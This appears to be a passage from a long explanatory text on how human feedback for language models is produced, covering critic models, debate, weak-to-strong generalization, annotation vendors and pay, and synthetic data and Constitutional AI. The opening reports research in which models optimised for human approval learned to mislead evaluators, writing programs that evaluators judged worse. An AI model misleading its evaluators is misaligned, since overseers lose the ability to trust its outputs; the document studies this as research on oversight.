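The programming result has held up better so far. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in a control run that rewarded programs for passing all their tests, evaluators did not get worse in the same way. The control run probably had the same length limits, in which case the limits alone can't explain the result.

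Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment is much evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models in standard RLHF.

### A model that points out errors

If annotators lack time or knowledge, another model could help them find possible errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that was trained at OpenAI to do this. It takes a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer it flags as wrong and explains the problem.

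Training a critic with RLHF raises the same difficulty, because annotators who can't find an error may also be unable to tell whether a critique is right. The researchers avoided much of this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug, checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, and then ranked several critiques of the program. Since the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily see which critiques had found them. Contractors agreed with each other more often on these comparisons than on critiques of unmodified answers, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

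CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by themselves. The median contractor had five years' experience with Python, and the median review took about 50 minutes. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know the relevant libraries or the bugs were hard to spot. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

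The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators rated answers that had been rated flawless, without seeing critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

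The 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it doesn't show that 24% of all the answers rated flawless were bad. The 6% figure comes from a separate re-rating without that filter. CriticGPT could have raised the figure by selecting worse answers, by helping reviewers see real errors or by leading them to accept errors that weren't there. The first two effects would improve the training data, but the third would damage it.

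CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques identified more real errors but also contained more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this tradeoff by sampling many critiques and changing how strongly they favoured longer ones, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

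Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a hidden error, and a critic flags 8 of those and 20 of the good ones. An annotator who has no help and approves everything makes 10 mistakes. An annotator who trusts every flag makes 22, missing 2 errors and rejecting 20 good answers. An annotator who accepts the 8 correct flags and dismisses 15 of the 20 false ones makes 7. The critic improves the labels only if people can check its claims better than they could find the errors themselves.

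Contractors in the study could do this to some extent. They started from CriticGPT's comments, deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve contractors' choices on harder problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one of which passed all its tests, and they could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues had to sample ChatGPT many times to find wrong solutions that could fool people, but the critic got only one attempt at each. A critic with more computing power might have done better.

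McAleese and colleagues evaluated the quality of critiques but did not compare a model trained on critic-assisted labels with one trained on ordinary labels. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent new ones, which training could amplify.

### Other ways of helping a judge

*Confirmation bias* (2025) later tested assistance outside programming. People checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, and one group also received research guidance from the same model. The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to judges who know that an AI system is usually but not always right. Such judges have good reason to trust the system in general but few clues about when to stop trusting it. Guidance from the same model could make this worse by directing the search towards evidence that fits its answer.

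If a timed review gives unfinished items a default answer, an AI assistant can change the outcome just by helping people finish, even if it doesn't improve their judgement of any single item. In a simulation for *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants decided whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, either alone or with an AI assistant that flagged possible problems. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case, and the participants had up to ten. When time ran out, the software marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied.

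In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge may not have to find them alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to produce reward labels when the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case. Its main result is that debate helps the weaker judge. The paper also cites 2025 research in which debate had the highest success rate of several oversight methods at a fixed difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised model, though every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

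A critic can be useful even if it is less able than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, wrote critiques for a model that solved 71.7%. With the critiques, the stronger model solved 75%. The gain was small, equivalent to two of the 60 problems, and poor critiques helped less.

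### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Besides using critics and debates to improve the judgements, developers might hope that a strong model trained on flawed judgements will do better than the people who made them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do the task.

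They called their measure the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the small supervisor's accuracy, $A_{\text{student}}$ is the large model's accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels, and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

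The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of the best remedies |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or inference | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Clear gains from training through models of intermediate size |
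| Predicting human comparisons of ChatGPT's answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points more |

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For comparisons, they first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without telling it which people had preferred. When they also stopped training at the best moment, they recovered 30% to 40% of the gap. But they could find that moment only by checking against the correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

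When training stops matters because the loss rewards the student model for copying its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and training, the student would copy perfectly and perform no better than the supervisor. In practice, students copied only some of the mistakes, and larger students copied fewer. A student trained on comparisons from a much smaller supervisor often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data.

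The poor result for comparisons matters most for RLHF, and Burns and colleagues do not settle the reason for it. One possible explanation is that a pretrained model can already distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, so a few rough labels are enough to train it for that task. It would probably be worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers OpenAI's annotators would choose, because the choice depends partly on the annotators' instructions and habits.

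Even the better results may overstate how well human supervision would work. Pretraining data contains a vast amount of human writing, so a future model may imitate human mistakes much more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students had probably also seen good human answers to similar tasks in pretraining, but a future model would have no such examples for tasks beyond human ability. The experiments also measured only how well the reward models predicted preferences, not what happens when reinforcement learning optimises a policy against them.

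### What later work adds

The measure can mislead when the two models are close in ability. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral 7B to supervise Llama 3 8B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the supposed ceiling was 89.1%, so there was no gap to recover. On school mathematics, the scores were 11.6% and 12.6%, so a gain of half a percentage point would have counted as recovering half the gap.

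*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the idea to tasks that take many steps, including simulated shopping and household chores. Strong models trained on a weak model's attempts consistently did better than the weak model, and the paper reports recovering up to 39.4% of the performance of a ceiling model trained on expert examples. On one set of simulated science tasks, a strong model trained on the weak model's attempts outperformed the ceiling model, which shows that training on expert examples doesn't always reveal the most a model can do.

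More labels won't necessarily close the remaining gap. In the mathematical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on a weak supervisor's labels doesn't lead to the correct answer, however many labels there are, because the supervisor's bias remains in the data. The result is for a simplified model of learning, but hidden errors also persist as labels are added.

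*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn which of a weak supervisor's labels to trust, and calls the result "near-lossless". It cites evidence that a model's internal activity can reflect whether an answer is correct even when the model answers incorrectly. It also warns that confident mistakes do the most damage when new examples differ from the supervisor's training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines such a shift for reward models by testing whether a strong model's gains from weak labels carry over to a different set of preferences.

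All these studies rely on tasks with known answers or existing human preferences, which the researchers hide from the student and use for scoring. A developer whose annotators can't judge the answers has neither, so can't calculate the ceiling or tell how much of the gap a model has recovered.

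## The annotation workforce and its quality control

If annotators can't judge an answer, a developer can try to hire people who can. AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers for work that general crowd workers used to do. But specialists will also miss errors if they are given ten minutes for a task that takes an hour, so data quality depends on whom a company hires, how it instructs, pays and checks them, and how much time it gives them.

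### From recruitment to rejection

Developers often buy annotation from a vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. The vendor recruits annotators, who study written guidelines and do trial tasks. Those who pass start producing data, reviewers check it, and the vendor or the developer rejects what isn't good enough. Each step can introduce defects.

Recruitment limits what the data can cover. For HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset from NVIDIA, Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators, all based in the US and fluent in English. They had no expertise in programming and weren't expected to know other languages. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore filtered out prompts that contained code or weren't in English.

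OpenAI used a screening test to choose InstructGPT's annotators. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and a score of about 6 out of 7 for the writing. A test like this removes careless people, but it also favours people who share the researchers' tastes. The separate group that later evaluated InstructGPT hadn't taken the test, yet its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The screened annotators produced useful data, but it isn't clear how much the screening contributed.

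Even careful annotators disagree when their guidelines are vague. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence. NVIDIA measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones. In the first ratings, agreement on coherence was only 0.169. NVIDIA then had to clarify, among other points, whether a coherent answer must also fit the earlier turns of a conversation. An answer that contradicts an earlier reply might deserve a 1 if this is required but a 4 if it isn't.

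A clear guideline can still set the wrong criteria. For a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told annotators who compared programs to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these comparisons chose the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test of judging ability. That is little better than chance, and a reward model trained on comparisons of science and mathematics answers scored 66.7% on the same pairs. The difference is only five of the 42 pairs, but the second model also did better on another test. The researchers suspect that the instructions on style caused the problem, because both tests count only correctness. The same comparisons could be useful to a developer who wants readable code.

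For NVIDIA's first dataset in the series, *HelpSteer* (2023), candidates took a training course that ended with a test of 35 sample responses. Trial tasks like this show whether people can follow the guidelines when they're trying to pass, but not how carefully they will work months later, when finishing faster may earn them more.

Reviewers face the same limits on time and knowledge as the people whose work they check, and sometimes earn less. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a researcher who writes as circe describes a friend's work for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The friend wrote mathematics problems for $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. The lower rate gives reviewers little reason to work through a difficult proof. This is a second-hand account of one person's work, so other projects may pay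 differently.

### Hiring specialists

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. NVIDIA used about 200 annotators for its datasets in 2023, 1,000 in 2024, and more than 6,400 from 77 countries and regions in 2025. For the 2025 dataset, annotators who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software engineering work experience.

AI companies began paying professionals to write down what counts as good work, according to Josh Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable, except at programming, where software can test whether code works. The companies wanted similar tests for law, finance and other professions. In one kind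 of project that Dzieza describes, a team acts out the business of an invented company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres, and produces a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and presentations. Another team then uses the files to write tasks that a model fails. Lambert likewise says that, apart from preference data, developers now use human annotators mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

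Mercor began as a recruiting company in 2023 and has become one of the largest suppliers of this work. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report from February 2026, that Mercor paid its experts more than $1 million a day. An analyst at the data company PitchBook estimated that the industry was worth at least $17 billion. By August, Mercor said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour, so many of them probably work part-time or wait for tasks.

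Advertised rates vary widely. Dzieza interviewed a writer, Katya, who answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, describes a philosophy job at $55 an hour that attracted a recent PhD graduate. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour. These hourly rates don't show how many hours people get or how much of their time is paid.

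Specialists can catch errors that other people miss, but they can't settle questions of taste. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier. Foody said this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny, and that the company would need experts who know the humour of different places.

NVIDIA's results give only modest evidence for the value of specialist annotators. A reward model trained on 4,918 science comparisons, judged by people with relevant degrees, scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, while one trained on 18,638 general comparisons scored 77.1%. The model trained on general data did slightly better on JudgeBench, at 69.7% against 68.9%. The specialists' comparisons therefore gave similar scores with just over a quarter as much data, but they also covered different prompts, so the benefit may not come from the annotators' expertise.

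### What the pay rewards

If a vendor pays $20 for each comparison, an annotator who takes an hour to check every claim earns $20 an hour, while one who skims and finishes in 20 minutes earns $60 an hour. If reviewers reject 30% of the skimmed comparisons and the vendor doesn't pay for them, the second annotator still earns $42 an hour. Skimming pays less than careful checking only if reviewers recognise and reject more than two-thirds of the skimmed comparisons.

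Hourly pay removes this incentive unless the vendor also limits the hours. Dzieza interviewed a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that models couldn't fulfil. Her time limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 5, and then to 3.5. If the job paid $50 an hour, someone who still needed 8 hours but was paid for 3.5 would earn about $22 for each hour worked.

Time limits can also hide how long the work takes. Chris, a television writer who feared losing his place on a Mercor project, switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions. He also switched it off whenever he ran over the limit, then finished the work unpaid. A manager who sees only the recorded times may conclude that the limit is generous and cut it again.

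Workers on other projects describe similar pressure. In October 2026, the Turkish news site bianet reported on Victoria, a communications expert who worked for an unnamed vendor. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid time fell from 20 hours a week to a total of 3 hours over her last two weeks. People who have to grab tasks this quickly can't choose the ones they know most about, and they may miss the next task if they spend extra time checking their work.

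Projects also end without warning, so the developer loses experienced annotators. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she joined, and the company cancelled it a few days later. A later project required harder work in the same time and paid $8 an hour less. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said demands rose while time limits and pay fell, and new recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports a similar complaint from November 2025, when contractors said Mercor had dropped them and then offered them a different project at a much lower rate. Annotators learn from difficult cases, so a new team may repeat mistakes the old one had stopped making.

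Guidelines may change during a project. On Victoria's project, the grading criteria kept shifting and team leaders rarely answered questions about them, so the data probably mixes judgements made under different rules.

These accounts come from a few workers, many of them anonymous, and bianet notes that some people do well in such jobs. The accounts show how bad data can arise, but not how much of it there is. Court cases may reveal more about working conditions. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, and Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft.

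### Paying only for questions that models get wrong

Developers learn little from questions that a model already answers correctly, so some projects pay only for difficult ones. On the Outlier project that circe describes, the friend earned nothing for a problem the model solved quickly, even if he had spent an hour on it.

Keeping only the problems where the model's answer differs from the annotator's can concentrate mistakes in the data. Suppose an annotator writes 100 mathematics problems with answers. The model solves 95 correctly, and the annotator's own answer is wrong for 5 of those 95. The two answers then differ on 10 problems, the 5 the model got wrong and the 5 the annotator got wrong. If the vendor keeps only those 10, the error rate rises from 5% to 50%. Ambiguous questions also pass the filter, because the model may reasonably choose a different meaning from the one the annotator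 intended.

This gets worse as the model improves. If the model solved 99 of the 100 problems and the annotator still made 5 mistakes, 5 of the 6 problems kept would have wrong answers. Reviewers therefore need to solve these problems independently. If they only check that the model disagreed with the annotator, they will approve the mistakes too.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Under this pressure, the retail specialist switched off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result looked machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. Her client therefore received a chatbot's guess about its own weaknesses instead of the knowledge of what goes wrong in a shop that it was paying her for.

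In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West measured how common it was for ordinary crowd workers to use language models for their tasks. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke data and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study covered only a few dozen people and a task that chatbots do well, so the rate may be lower for other work. In a follow-up with other researchers, also on summaries, about 30% of workers used a model when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one and blocking copy and paste cut this by about half.

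Neither study measured specialists who compare answers for a vendor. AI use is harder to detect in their work because a comparison may produce only a click and a sentence or two of explanation. Data companies strictly forbid the use of AI and say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and catch cheating, but their employees told Dzieza that removing machine-written material is a constant struggle.

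Checking whether annotators agree doesn't solve the problem of annotators using chatbots to do their work. If three people each choose the better answer 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If all three paste the answers into the same chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time, they may agree on every comparison and still be right only 75% of the time. If only two of them use the chatbot, a vendor that removes annotators who often disagree with the others could remove the one who did the work herself.

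### Disputes over Scale AI's data

In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported, based on internal documents, that contributors to a Scale AI project for Google had submitted large amounts of what managers called spam in 2023 and 2024. The spam included gibberish and text from ChatGPT, and many of the contributors lacked the expertise the project needed. Scale AI said the article was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before any data reached a customer.

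That August, TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's new AI laboratory considered Scale AI's data poor and preferred to work with Surge AI and Mercor. Meta had invested about $14 billion in Scale AI two months earlier. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems.

Neither report included an independent check of the data that customers received. The documents Inc. saw are evidence of bad submissions, and Scale AI's reply concerns the data left after filtering, so both could be accurate. Bad submissions can matter because even a small amount of deliberately corrupted data can alter a model's behaviour.

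Lambert describes other data companies that delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Smaller customers may also have to wait, since vendors favour large budgets and well-known names.

### Checks that improved the data

HelpSteer2 is the best-documented example of successful quality control. At least three people rated every answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Answers had an average of 3.41 raters, so about one in five needed the extra two. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another. Each annotation also went through at least two human reviews, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others.

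| Stage | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on correctness | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| After clearer guidelines and checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 |

The last step removed about 10% of the remaining examples, those where annotators still differed by more than two points. In all, NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations.

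Part of the rise in agreement comes from selecting ratings that agree. If five people choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping three that match would produce perfect agreement by chance. HelpSteer2 used finer scales and usually only three raters, which makes this effect smaller, but the published figures don't separate it from the benefit of clearer guidelines. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that filtering also removes some honest differences of opinion.

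Better evidence comes from the reward models. NVIDIA trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on four datasets and tested the results on RewardBench:

| Training data | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs of answers | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | Over 10,000 branching conversations | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | Over 37,000 rated answers | 66.1% |

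The first HelpSteer also had a training course and at least two human reviews of each annotation, but only one person rated each answer. The contrast with HelpSteer2 suggests that reviews are a poor substitute for having more people rate each answer independently, but it doesn't prove this, because HelpSteer2's answers also came from stronger and more varied models. NVIDIA also credits its training method. The reward model learns to predict a separate score for each quality, including wordiness, so it can more easily distinguish a long answer from a good one.

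HelpSteer3-Preference used similar checks on more than 40,000 comparisons, and agreement reached 0.890. Two reward models, each trained on part of the data, set records of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, respectively. Training on all the data gave scores of 78.5% and 68.9%, hardly better than the 77.3% and 68.6% from HelpSteer2's comparisons, a dataset less than a quarter of the size. Even with careful annotation, adding more data helped little when the parts followed different standards.

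### Why outsiders can check so little

As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released both all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases he names are the HelpSteer datasets. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers from publishing the data they buy, and developers have their own reasons for not disclosing how they train their models. Meta, for example, reported using 10 million examples for Llama 3's instruction tuning and preference training, but Wang, Dong and colleagues note that it gave no further details.

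The annotators know little more. Mercor's managers refer only to "the client", and its contracts forbid workers who learn the client's identity to share it, even with colleagues. On public forums, workers replace the projects' code names with their own, such as Poe for Raven. Katya didn't know whose model she was training or what it was for. Without that information, it is hard for an annotator to judge what the model's users would want.

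A vendor that works for several competing developers can also leak their methods. When Mercor disclosed in 2026 that hackers had broken into its systems, Meta paused all work with the company while it investigated. Futurism suggests that clients worried most that rivals would learn their training methods.

If more developers published their data, outsiders could find differences between vendors like those in HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI managed that dataset's English comparisons, and another vendor, Translated, managed the multilingual ones. Scale AI's annotators usually called one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often saw only a slight difference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

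The reward models differed too. The model trained on the English data picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A developer who bought from a single vendor would have had no other judgements to compare, and might have taken the stronger preference for length as typical of people in general.

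## Replacing human writers and judges with models

Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that one human preference comparison costs about $1 in 2026, and sometimes more than $10, while a model such as GPT-4o can make one for less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 with people and less than $1,000 with a model. Models can also write demonstrations, and they have replaced people more in that work than in judging responses.

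### A model that writes its own demonstrations

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the pretrained GPT-3 produce the data for its own instruction tuning. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. Everything else came from GPT-3, in four steps:

1. GPT-3 reads eight instructions, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and writes new ones.
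2. It decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as labelling a review positive or negative.
3. It writes an input and an answer for the instruction. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and then writes an input to match.
4. Software removes repetitive or unusable results and adds the remaining tasks to the pool for the next round.

The reversed order in the third step prevents the data from being skewed toward one answer. When GPT-3 wrote the inputs first for a task on spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences, so nearly all the answers would have been the same.

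In the fourth step, the software compares each new instruction with the existing ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. It rejects instructions that score 0.7 or more. "Write a poem about the moon" and "Write a poem about the sea" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the software would keep only one of them. It would keep both "Write a poem about the moon" and "Compose some lunar verses", because the filter compares wording, not meaning. The software also drops examples with the same input but different answers, but it doesn't check whether an answer is right.

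The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them by hand:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

Although nearly half the examples had a flaw, training on them raised GPT-3's average ROUGE-L score against reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

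GPT-3 could improve a lot by learning the form of an answer, because before instruction tuning it mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when the answer was complete. Wang and colleagues point out that most of its flawed examples still had the right format or were partly correct. ROUGE-L also rewards overlap in wording, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the model became more truthful. Human data still helped. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on an existing collection of tasks similar to those in the test, and 51.6 after training on both that collection and its own examples.

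A model that writes its own instructions can also keep returning to the same few subjects. *Self-Instruct* tried to prevent this with its filter. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) instead starts from a list of topics, removes duplicates, and has the model write instructions for each remaining topic.

### Learning from a stronger model

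The Alpaca dataset used Self-Instruct's method of generating instructions but took its answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Many of Alpaca's answers were still wrong. According to Lambert, GPT-4 made it practical to produce and check training data with models, because models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were not reliable enough.

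Datasets have since grown much larger. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts Alpaca at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example therefore grew from about 190 tokens to more than 8,000, most of them presumably step-by-step reasoning. Few developers could afford to pay people to write that much.

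In its simplest form, distillation is ordinary instruction tuning with a model's answers in place of an annotator's. A developer who can see the stronger model's probabilities can use more information. The stronger model, called the teacher, gives every possible next token a probability, and the weaker one, called the student, learns to match all of them:

$$L = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

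Here $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ at position $t$, $p$ is the student's, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose an answer to the moon prompt begins "The astronauts picked up", and the teacher gives "rocks" a probability of 0.6 and "stones" 0.3. If the written answer continues with "rocks", instruction tuning teaches the student only that word. Training on the teacher's full probabilities also teaches it that "stones" would have been fine. An annotator's demonstration doesn't include probabilities for the alternatives.

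A student that learns only from the teacher's text also gets no examples of how to continue after its own mistakes, so one bad token can lead to others. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher evaluates every token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the reward is 1.1; if the student's probability was 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.01, the reward is −3.0. Human feedback is much coarser, since an annotator usually gives one judgement for a whole answer.

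Lambert names Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation. The student and teacher usually have to divide text into the same tokens, which is partly why the method works best within one laboratory's family of models. The most capable model has no stronger teacher, but it can learn from itself with some help. When the software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model, a judge model looked for common bugs in Composer's work and inserted a hint where it found one. Composer then learned to write as it would have with the hint, even when the hint was removed.

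Developers can also adapt the questions to the student, the model being trained. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, repeatedly picked the 1,000 questions on which a small model was least certain of its answers. For most tasks, GPT-4o then wrote a new question similar to each one, with a worked solution, and the small model trained on the results. On four sets of problems in mathematics and logic, this worked better than generating the same number of examples in advance. Choosing questions by the student's uncertainty was at least as effective as choosing them by a large model's ratings of the student's answers, and it cost less. The method needs a starting set of questions, and it was tested only on tasks with definite answers.

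### Answers that annotators can't improve

In Lambert's judgment, distillation now gives better answers than most people can write at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Several results are consistent with this. Meta found in 2023 that its fine-tuned model often wrote about as well as its annotators. Ma and colleagues later improved a dataset far more by replacing old chatbot answers with new ones than by changing who wrote the instructions.

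OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tested whether physicians could improve models' answers to health questions. They could improve answers from 2024 models, but they didn't make answers from models released in spring 2025 clearly better. The newer models had therefore caught up with physicians at writing these answers. This doesn't show that the models were better at medicine, since writing chat replies isn't a normal part of a physician's job. People also still decided what counted as a good answer, because physicians had written the scoring criteria.

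Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, offer weaker evidence from training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 human-written answers, and on model-written answers to the same instructions. Both kinds of data weakened the models' safeguards in tests with harmful questions, but only the human answers tended to lower the quality of the models' output. Dolly's answers are about a third as long as the model-written ones, so part of the difference may come from length. Careful specialists with more time could presumably write better answers than Dolly's contributors did.

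### Judging by written principles

In AI feedback, a model compares two answers in place of an annotator, and the rest of RLHF stays the same. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers, so they wrote a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages.

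The first stage produces demonstrations. It starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer according to a principle, for example by identifying anything harmful or illegal, and it responds that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy. They next prompt it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the break-in. They repeat the criticism and rewriting several times with randomly chosen principles, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final answers.

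The second stage replaces the annotators' comparisons with a model's. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and another model chooses the one that better fits a given principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices together with human comparisons of helpfulness.

The principles set out what the judge should value, as guidelines do for annotators. They also make policy much easier to change. A company that decides its assistant should start answering questions about medicine doses can rewrite a principle and have a model judge its old comparisons again, without waiting for a vendor. It is also easier to read ten principles than to work out what tens of thousands of individual choices add up to.

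But a short principle leaves most cases open. A judge instructed to prefer the less harmful answer must still determine whether refusing to state a drug dose is harmful. It has to rely on what it learned in pretraining and from earlier human feedback. It may be more consistent than a group of annotators, but it may also be consistently wrong. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a larger group of people should develop future ones.

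The researchers tested whether models could judge answers by giving them 438 pairs to compare, including 217 subtle cases. The researchers had mostly written these pairs themselves. Large models that reasoned before choosing did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Crowd workers preferred the final assistant to assistants that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

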